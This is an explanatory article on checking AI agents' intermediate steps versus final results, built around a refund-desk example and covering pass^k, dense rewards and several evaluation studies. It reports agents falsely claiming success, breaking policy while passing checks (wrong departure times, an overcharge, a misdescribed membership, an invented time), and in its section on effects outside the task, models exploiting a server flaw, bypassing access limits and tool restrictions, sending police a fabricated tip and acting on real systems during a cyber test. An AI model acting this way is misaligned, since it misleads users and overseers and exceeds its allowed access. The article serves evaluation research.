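# Checking an AI agent's intermediate steps or only its final result, and the comparison with dense and sparse rewards

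## Agents, trajectories and two ways to judge them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may query a database, edit a file, run a program or send a message. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, change bookings and research questions, and a single task can take from a few steps to more than a hundred. When a run ends, someone has to decide whether the agent did the task properly. An outcome check uses only what the run leaves behind: the final reply, the final state of a database, or test results. A process check uses one or more of the intermediate steps.

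*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the evaluation of trained agents as still largely centred on final success. This raises the questions of what outcome checks miss and whether feedback on the steps makes agents more reliable. A published comparison with the "dense rewards" of reinforcement learning, which are training signals that arrive at many steps of a run, suggests that it does.

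### A refund, step by step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated customer-support desk to test automated judges. A customer asks for a refund on an order. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility before refunding any money. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case to a human if no refund is due, and reply to the customer.

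Suppose the order cost €120 and the policy sets a restocking fee of 10%. A correct run goes like this:

1. The agent looks up the customer by email address and gets back the customer's record.
2. It looks up the order and learns which item the customer bought and at what price.
3. It reads the refund policy for that item, including the 10% fee.
4. It calls the eligibility tool, which authorises a refund of €108.
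5. It issues a refund of €108.
6. It tells the customer that €108 is on its way.

The trajectory is the full record of such a run: messages, tool calls, tool results and any written reasoning. Mohammadi's trajectories store each step as a thought, a tool call and an observation (what the tool returned).

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may say at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

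The support desk's refund tool does not require an eligibility check. It accepts any positive amount up to the order total, as long as the order exists and has not already had a refund. Mohammadi made it permissive on purpose, reasoning that a real payments interface would behave the same way. Only the written procedure requires the agent to check eligibility first, so an agent that skips the check gets no error message.

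### Three kinds of outcome check

The easiest outcome check is to read the agent's final reply. A person or an LLM judge (a language model asked to grade another model's output) reads the customer's request and the agent's last message, then decides whether the message resolves the request. In the refund case, the person or model can read a sentence about €108 but has no independent way of knowing whether any money moved.

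A state check inspects the database rather than the agent's account of events. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, compares the database at the end of each conversation with the one that a correct run would have produced. A run scores 1 if the two match and the agent's messages contain the information the user needed, such as a particular sum of money. Otherwise it scores 0. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages in any way.

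This only works if each task has a single correct end state, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the simulated customers' instructions until no ambiguity remained and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find faulty tasks. The method can still reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model got the user a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, but it failed the task as written.

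Running tests is the usual method for agents that write code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, runs a project's test suite on the agent's changes and passes them only if they fix the failing tests without breaking others. Tests can cover office work too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses small checking programs for 507 business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access. A test sets conditions on the result, so more than one end state may satisfy it. For the refund, the conditions might be that the order carries one refund of €108 and that no other customer's record has changed. An agent passes a task in this benchmark only if every condition holds.

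### What a process check adds

A process check examines the trajectory. It can be a short program, such as Mohammadi's rule checker, which goes through the steps in order and raises a flag if, for instance, a refund occurs with no successful eligibility check before it, or if the agent passes a tool an order number that appears neither in the request nor in any earlier result. It can also be an LLM judge instructed to compare every step with the procedure.

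The difference shows when a run goes wrong. Suppose the agent skips step 4, overlooks the fee and refunds the full €120.

| Check | What it covers in the refund case | Result if the agent skips step 4 and refunds €120 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reply | The request and the final message | A plausible message about a €120 refund; nothing in it reveals the fee |
| Comparing the database | The refund on the order, and every other record | Fails: €120 where the expected state has €108 |
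| Running tests | The conditions someone wrote down in advance | Fails, if one of them concerns the amount |
| Process check | All six steps, with the arguments and results of each call | Fails: no eligibility result precedes the refund |

If there were no restocking fee, the correct refund would be €120. The agent that skipped the check would pay that amount, and the database and the reply would both be correct. Only the process check would detect a problem. Such a run is a corrupt success, meaning that it passes an outcome check even though the agent broke a required rule or misinformed the user along the way. When they introduced τ-bench, Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still get full marks.

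Many evaluations check both the end state and the steps. Anthropic's illustrative test for a refund agent requires an end state in which the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The agent must also call an identity check, the refund tool with an amount of at most $100, and a confirmation tool, all within ten turns. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 555 tasks in business software, counts a strict success only when every applicable check passes. Its checks cover the agent's actions, their arguments and order, the final state and the reply.

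Anthropic nevertheless advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not think of. It generally recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. This is sound advice when the agent is free to choose its path, but it fits less well when the path is itself a requirement, as when an agent must check eligibility before making a payment.

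### One success and repeated success

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Two measures account for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work in which someone can inspect several attempts and keep the best. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the tasks. It suits a support desk, where each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

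If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, and the attempts are independent, pass^k is 0.9 multiplied by itself k times:

| Attempts (k) | All succeed (pass^k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 12% | over 99.9% |

Evaluators don't know an agent's true success rate, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. For nine successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 84 of them avoid the single failure, so the estimate is 84/120, or 0.70. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which is 1 here because any three runs must include a success.

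Real agents usually have a higher pass^k than the table suggests, because their failures cluster on particular tasks. If an agent always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, its average success rate is 90%, and so is its pass^k for every k. Actual results fall between this extreme and full independence.

The gap can still be wide. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every attempt had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, that second figure would have been less than 0.1%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap on a smaller scale. Of 24 tasks with at least one pass in five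 runs, only 12 had five passes.

Reliability can also mean more than repeated success. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability and safety. Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure can't replace pass^k. Trajectory consistency compares the actions an agent takes across runs, since an agent that acts differently each time is harder to audit. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

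Both pass@k and pass^k have the weaknesses of the check used to score each run. If a state check passes refunds issued without the eligibility step, an agent that skips that step in all 20 runs can have a perfect pass^20.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the consequences. Bista (2026) describes the basic loop in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the refund case, the policy is the language model, and an action is its next message or tool call. The tools, the database and the customer make up the environment.

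Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onwards. Textbooks write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return matters more than the immediate reward because a useful step often pays off late. Reading the refund policy earns nothing at the time, and the correct refund depends on it.

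A sparse reward comes only at the end of a run, so the six steps of a correct refund would receive 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Li and colleagues trained agents this way, using the result of their outcome checks directly as the reward. A dense reward comes at many steps, for example 0.1 for each of the first five steps done correctly and 0.5 for a correct finish.

Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which steps of a run caused its success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the agent performs the first four steps perfectly and then refunds €120 instead of €108. The run earns 0, which doesn't show that the fifth step was the wrong one. Several common training methods apply the same correction to everything the model wrote during the run. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, that agent runs now span 10 to more than 100 turns, so one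 wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. A corrupt success, by contrast, earns the full reward, so training reinforces the skipped eligibility check along with everything else.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, measured how little of a run shows up in a final-state check. The retail tasks in τ²-bench took a chain of five to eight tool calls to complete, but in 98% of runs the database showed progress on only one turn, the final write. The earlier calls were lookups, which don't change the database, but the final write needed the order and item numbers they returned. The refund is similar, with four steps that only read data followed by one that moves money.

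Rewarding the lookups as well is one possible remedy, and one of several kinds of feedback on steps. A check that detects a missing eligibility call after the run has ended measures the agent but doesn't change its next run. The same check, placed before the refund tool, can hold back the payment and give the agent a chance to correct itself. If the check is used as a reward in training, it changes the model and therefore every later run.

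## What a check of the final result cannot see

An outcome check that reads only the final reply and the database cannot distinguish a faulty run from a clean one if both end with the same reply and the same database. It has to give both runs the same verdict, so it either misses the fault or rejects good work.

Let r(x) be what the check reads from a run x, and let g be the rule that turns r(x) into a verdict. If r(x₁) = r(x₂), then g(r(x₁)) = g(r(x₂)) for every g, so the check can't distinguish the two runs. Replacing a simple comparison with a very capable LLM judge changes g but not r. A judge that answers partly at random can't distinguish them either, because it is equally likely to give either run a failing verdict.

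A checker may know from experience how often a particular ending hides a fault, but it can still only guess whether a given run has one. If 20% of the runs that end with a certain reply and database state skipped the eligibility check, passing all of them is wrong 20% of the time, and no other rule based on the same information makes fewer mistakes. To do better, the checker has to read more than the reply and the database.

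### Where a refund can go wrong

Each of these faults at the support desk shows up in only one place:

| Fault | Final reply | Final database | Steps before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the correct €108, then answers a question the customer didn't ask | Shows the fault | Looks correct | Look correct |
| The refund tool returns a success message, but the payment system fails to record the refund | Looks correct | Shows the fault | Look correct |
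| No fee applies, and the agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility | Looks correct | Looks correct | Show the fault |

The unrecorded payment is a reason to keep outcome checks even when someone reads every step. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) point out in *Willful Disobedience* that tool calls can fail silently or return outdated results. They also found that a conversation's record doesn't reliably reveal errors in the final database.

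Many real faults show up in more than one place. If the agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, the fault is visible in both the database and the steps, and only the reply looks right.

### Claims of success after a failed run

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies how often agents say they have completed a task when the state of the environment shows they have not. The paper calls such a run a "false success".

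Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent's last message claimed success. The share was 45% in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. Across models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These false successes made up about 6% of all runs.

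These figures depend on the wording of the last message. Advani searched for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and the resulting labels matched a manual review of 200 failed runs 91.5% of the time. The search doesn't test whether the agent did what it claimed, so an agent that wrongly cancelled a reservation and correctly said so could also count as a false success.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because agents record "success" or "fail" in a database after carrying out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%). This count covers only two agent designs, running on older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes the other designs because they recorded success whenever they finished.

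The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated user operates a phone and can see whether a repair worked. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes.

A database comparison catches a false success because the expected change is missing or wrong. But in Advani's tests, LLM judges that read the whole transcript did only a little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones.

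### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Corrupt successes are the opposite case, since the database is right. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common they are on τ-bench. They looked for contradictions between the policy, the data returned by tools, the agent's actions and the agent's statements, using four checks:

- **Policy compliance** compares the agent's actions with the policy. A refund without an eligibility check fails.
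- **Policy faithfulness** compares what the agent says about the policy with the policy itself. An agent fails if it tells the customer that returns are free when there is a 10% fee.
- **Execution consistency** compares the agent's claims about its actions with its actual tool calls. Announcing a refund and not issuing it fails.
- **Data faithfulness** compares the facts the agent states with the results of its tool calls. Quoting €118 when the tool returned €108 fails.

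Two further checks test whether the agent respected the user's wishes and whether it answered the user's questions. Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Cao and colleagues multiply all six results by the ordinary success score, which is also 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the whole score zero.

They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all released in 2025, four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 also served as the LLM judge, which received the policy, the correct solution to the task and the full transcript.

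| Model and domain | Success before gating | Success after gating | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 before gating | pass^4 after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
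| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%. The ranking of the models also changed. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the outcome check alone but fell behind it after gating.

GPT-5 could usually do a task properly at least once in four attempts. Its retail pass@4 only fell from 92% to 87%. But it was inconsistent, completing just 24% of the retail tasks without a violation in all four attempts.

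Some of the violations would have harmed a real customer. Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a passenger on the correct flights but told him one left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 11 pm. The database recorded the right flight, so the run got full marks. In a run by Mistral-Large-3, the user agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209.

In another case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, and GPT-5 had done both. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

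Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes. They confirmed 124 and rejected seven as false positives. In one of the seven, the judge treated an agent's explicit refusal as an approval. In others, the simulated user ended the conversation before the agent could act, and the judge counted this against the agent. Removing the false positives lowers GPT-5's corrupt share in the airline tasks from 27% to 25%, so they explain little of the result.

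The review covers only the airline tasks, and only runs that the judge had flagged. Violations that GPT-5 missed, including any in its own runs, would not appear in it.

It also revealed a fault in the benchmark. A simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking instead. She accepted, but her message also contained the marker that ends a conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. It would have failed if GPT-5 had had one more turn and made the booking.

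### Violations that leave a normal database

Whereas Cao and colleagues looked for violations in successful runs, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, started from violations and checked whether the database revealed them. Their tool uses a language model to collect the rules the agent should follow from its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and general knowledge of the business. For each rule, it then creates a situation where the rule applies and simulates a user who may tempt the agent to break it.

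In one test, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card without ever establishing whose reservation it is. The resulting database is the same as if Bob had properly made the request himself, so comparing databases cannot reveal the error.

Quan and colleagues tested 504 rules on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom agents, three times each with two models. They read every run and counted a violation only if they agreed that it was one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of the rules at least once, and Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121.

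For each run with a violation, they asked whether the final database was one that no rule-abiding run could have produced. If a rule-abiding run could have produced it, the final state alone can't reveal the violation. This was so for 60% of the runs with a violation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59% on Qwen-3.8-Flash:

| What the run did to the database | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
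| Left it unchanged | 42% | 37% |
| Changed it to a state that a rule-abiding run could also produce | 18% | 22% |
| Changed it to a state that no rule-abiding run could produce | 40% | 41% |

The 60% is a share of only the runs in which something went wrong. Violations were much rarer, even though the tests were designed to provoke them. When the simulated users behaved normally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule under test in 1.2% of runs. Over all three rounds, two of which used tactics such as supplying a false premise, it broke the rule in 7.7% of runs. The proportions could also differ among ordinary customers, few of whom ask to change a stranger's booking.

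About half of the rules that DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke (45 of 89) were not in its instructions or tool descriptions. For example, nobody had told the airline agent that the person making a request must own the reservation. A business would still want to know about such a failure, but whoever wrote the instructions is partly at fault.

### How the choice of rules changes the count

Published violation rates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and grades each run against them. They applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

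Nearly all of that 83% may come from a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. Sharma and colleagues count 449 messages that break it, apparently spread over 128 of Claude's 140 runs. Even if the other 12 runs all had perfect scores, at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have broken this rule, so at most two of the 48 flagged runs were flagged only for other violations. The counts don't show how many of the 46 also broke a more serious rule.

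Quan and colleagues also saw models break the one-message rule, but left these violations out of their results. With users who behaved normally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 69.3% of runs and Qwen-3.8-Flash in 32.2%. Including these violations would have raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's violation rate in those tests from 1.2% to at least 69%. The 1.2% figure is itself conservative because it covers only the rule that each test was designed for.

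Other violations in the AgentPex results vary widely in importance. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying the customer's identity, which could let a stranger into someone's account. Claude skipped the calculator tool 11 times and did the arithmetic in its message. Sharma and colleagues give one example, $248 + $259 = $507, and the answer is correct.

One run shows how minor violations add up. A customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find the ones that clashed. The agent found them, cancelled the two she chose, and got a perfect outcome score. AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. It deducted points for the remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which breaks a rule against subjective comments, for four messages that combined text with a tool call, and for not looking up the reservations again after the cancellations. That lookup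 was a step in a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, so skipping it is weaker evidence of a fault than breaking a written rule.

Extracting rules automatically can also make one mistake count twice. The ban on combining text and tool calls concerns the order of work, but a language model may also list it as a formatting rule, and a run that breaks it then loses points under both headings. Quan and colleagues found that 12% of the 551 rules their tool extracted were wrong, including a ban on PO box addresses that the business had never imposed.

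Cao and colleagues' results are sensitive to the same choice. Their gate gives every violation equal weight, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Kimi-K2-Thinking failed one run because it said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention an exception for cabin upgrades. The gate gives that omission the same weight as a departure time that is wrong by six hours.

The case tables allow a narrower count that covers only policy compliance, which includes forbidden actions and decisions but not false statements. On this count, 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline runs remain, along with 14 of Kimi-K2-Thinking's 36 and 23 of Mistral-Large-3's 63. The corrupt share of airline successes falls to roughly 11%, 15% and 28%, from 27%, 38% and 78% under the full gate. Corrupt success is still common, particularly for Mistral-Large-3. The narrower count isn't automatically better, though,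 because false statements can also harm customers, such as one who plans a journey around a false departure time.

A violation rate means little unless readers know which rules it covers. Separate rates are more useful, showing how often an agent skipped an identity check, charged an amount the customer hadn't agreed to, or broke a formatting rule. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive equally urgent alerts for all of these violations will soon stop paying attention to them.

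### Effects outside the task

A database comparison covers only one database. An agent with internet access can also affect people and computers unrelated to its task, and the expected final state doesn't include them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

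In the clearest example of a side effect, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, as IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts. The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A score based on the agent's final answer would be the same with or without the tip. Only a record of the agent's actions, or a complaint from the police, could reveal it. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

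A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute had more serious results. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find some hidden data, called the flag. The model could reach the internet during the test, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The obvious outcome check is whether the model retrieved the flag, but that doesn't distinguish runs that stayed inside the simulated network from runs that didn't.

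Finding such actions requires searching the trajectories, and the search can miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic's September 2026 report, describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

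The argument from identical inputs also applies to process checks. A process check can't detect anything in a transcript it doesn't receive, or any effect the transcript doesn't record. For instance, the log of a form submission contains the text of the tip, but not what the police did with it.

### When an outcome check is enough

An outcome check is enough when every fault that matters would change something the check tests. Some tasks come close to this. Suppose an agent on an isolated computer writes a function that sorts a list. The user doesn't care which files the agent opened or how many attempts it needed. If the tests cover the kinds of input the function will receive, they cover nearly everything the user cares about.

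The support desk doesn't meet this condition, because its refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. Its owner could change the tool to pay only if an eligibility result is recorded for that order and amount. Any refund in the database would then prove that the check had taken place. Alternatively, the database could store the time of every eligibility check, so that an outcome check could confirm that each refund had one before it.

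Quan and colleagues recommend enforcing rules in the tools when they concern structured data, such as who owns a reservation, which values are valid or which call must come first. This would have stopped Alice from changing Bob's booking. It works less well for rules about conversation. A tool can require a field confirming that the customer agreed, but the agent fills in that field. Only the messages show whether the customer actually agreed and what the agent had told them about the price.

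Cost is seldom a good reason to check only the final result. Sharma and colleagues report that checking one run with AgentPex costs about two cents, for roughly nine calls to a small model. The time people spend on the alerts is a larger burden, and it depends on how carefully someone has chosen the rules.

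## Rules, milestones and gates

A process check written as a program needs a record of the run, conditions to test against it, and a formula that turns the results into a score.

### What the record contains

The simplest record is the agent's own log of messages and tool calls. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, keep three independent records for each run of their benchmark, whose 300 tasks range from sorting email to analysing video:

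- The execution trace lists every tool call and its result.
- The audit logs come from the simulated services, such as mail and calendar. Each service writes down every request it receives.
- The environment snapshot shows what the agent left behind, including its files.

The software collects all three out of the agent's view. If an agent tells a customer it has emailed a receipt, the mail service's log shows whether a request arrived and which address it contained.

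*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark of phone-assistant tasks, saves a copy of the databases at every turn. A program can then test whether a setting was on when the agent sent a message, which it couldn't determine from a copy saved only at the end of the run.

### Rules on order, arguments and forbidden actions

One way to check a record is to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. The exact-match metric in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* gives 1 if the agent made the same calls in the same order, and 0 otherwise. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also offers two looser settings. In-order matching allows extra calls between the expected ones, and any-order matching ignores the order.

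None of these settings suits the refund desk. Take a reference list that runs customer, order, policy, eligibility, refund:

| What the agent did differently | Exact match | In-order match | Any-order match | Rule: eligibility before refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order before the customer | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Read the policy twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Issued the refund, then checked eligibility | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

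Only the third run contains a real fault. Any-order matching misses it, and the two stricter settings also reject a harmless change in the order of the lookups. The rule in the last column classifies all three runs correctly because the only order it enforces is the one that matters, that a successful eligibility check for the same purchase must come before every refund.

Rules on arguments can require a fixed value, such as a refund of €108, or a value from an earlier result, such as the refund amount the eligibility tool returned. ToolSandbox supports the second kind by taking the output of one tool call and looking for it in a later one. It can also test whether a given database changed between two events.

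A forbidden-action rule describes a tool call the agent must not make, usually unless some condition holds. Ye and colleagues wrote 125 of these rules for 86 of their tasks. For example, the rules forbid an agent to email someone without authorisation in the task, or to close a ticket while the problem remains. A program checks the tool calls and audit logs against the rules without using a language model.

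Lu and colleagues call their forbidden events "minefields" and use them mainly in tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to get it. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, so the run scored 0.

An agent can satisfy a rule against certain actions by doing nothing. On ToolSandbox's impossible tasks, the small model Mistral-7B scored 77 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42, although Mistral-7B averaged 30 over the whole benchmark and GPT-4o averaged 73. Lu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high score to its difficulty in recognising when to call a tool at all. Prohibitions are therefore more informative when the agent is also required to achieve something.

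### One reference path and many valid ones

Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, which reflects a common objection to process checks. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives the same advice for complex tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, starts from the observation that two agents can solve the same task through different valid sequences. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynSTEER* that matching against a single path penalises legitimate exploration.

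This is a strong objection to reference lists. It has less force against a partial order, which requires certain steps and fixes their order only where one has to precede another. In a ToolSandbox task, a user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments.
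3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent may complete milestones 1 and 2 in either order. It may also try to send the message first, get an error, switch the service on and try again. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately by counting turns.

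To score a run, the program compares each milestone with each turn and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity:

score = (1/m) × (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₘ)

Here m is the number of milestones. If the first three match fully and the stored message has a similarity of 0.8, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95. The message's similarity is a geometric mean of how well the number and the text match, so a wrong number makes it 0 however well the text matches. A match with a minefield makes the whole score 0.

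Someone still has to decide which steps are necessary. For ToolSandbox's 1,032 scenarios, one expert wrote the milestones and another attempted each task in the role of the agent. The scenarios then went through at least four rounds of tests with several models. Lu and colleagues report that this process required deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the method hard to scale.

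Other researchers have tried to automate the work. Shi and colleagues use a language model to draft several plans for a task. A program discards plans that name non-existent tools or contain circular dependencies, then keeps the milestones and ordering constraints that appear in a majority of the rest. With five valid plans, a milestone must appear in at least three. *AgentLens* instead merges at least two successful runs of the same task into a graph. Runs that begin alike share a path, which branches where they diverge. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that handle images as well as text, keeps a reference list but matches it loosely, ignoring the order of calls within a step and giving credit for a correct call made after an earlier mistake.

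These methods reduce the problem, but a correct run that is unusual can still lose points under either one. A majority of plans may include a step that is convenient but unnecessary, and merged runs contain only the routes that some agent has already taken.

### Partial credit for unfinished work

Milestones also show how far an agent got before it failed. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early measure of this kind, the progress rate, because most models at the time failed nearly all the tasks in agent benchmarks and so scored about the same.

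For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate is the largest share of them that the agent has reached at any point so far:

progress = max over states s of (1/K) × (f(s, g₁) + … + f(s, g_K))

The function f is 1 if state s matches the labelled state for a subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. One household task, putting a clean egg in the microwave, has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. An agent that takes out the egg and then gets stuck has a progress rate of 0.5. Because the formula keeps the highest value, the rate doesn't fall if the agent later undoes its work.

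The benefit is visible in two small models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, which completed 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks but had progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures can also rank models differently. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). In tasks with tools, the larger model often failed to issue the final "finish" action. A developer who saw only the success rates might conclude that it was worse at the work itself.

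Ma and colleagues compared the progress rate with human ratings of 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task, and the correlation exceeded 0.95 for every kind. The raters were four of the paper's authors, who did not see the automatic scores. The researchers also labelled the subgoals by hand and edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. In those problems, they avoided the objection about alternative routes by changing the task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends the progress rate to conversations with users, and an LLM judge checks subgoals written as short notes.

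Partial credit can mislead when someone converts it into a pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. A run that matches three of the four milestones in the text-message task scores 0.75, so it would count as a success even if the missing milestone were sending the message.

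### DevAI: three scores for the same runs

AgentBoard treats subgoals as a sequence. DevAI, a benchmark of 55 AI development tasks, arranges 365 requirements in graphs that show which depend on others. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues built DevAI for *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), mainly to test whether an AI agent can replace human graders, but they also had people grade every run.

In one task, the user wants images with hidden text, made by following a particular blog post. There are three requirements:

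- **R0:** Write the script for generating the images, following the post's instructions.
- **R1:** Save the generated images at 1080p resolution. This depends on R0.
- **R2:** Create images that hide the word "FUTURE" and save them. This depends on R1.

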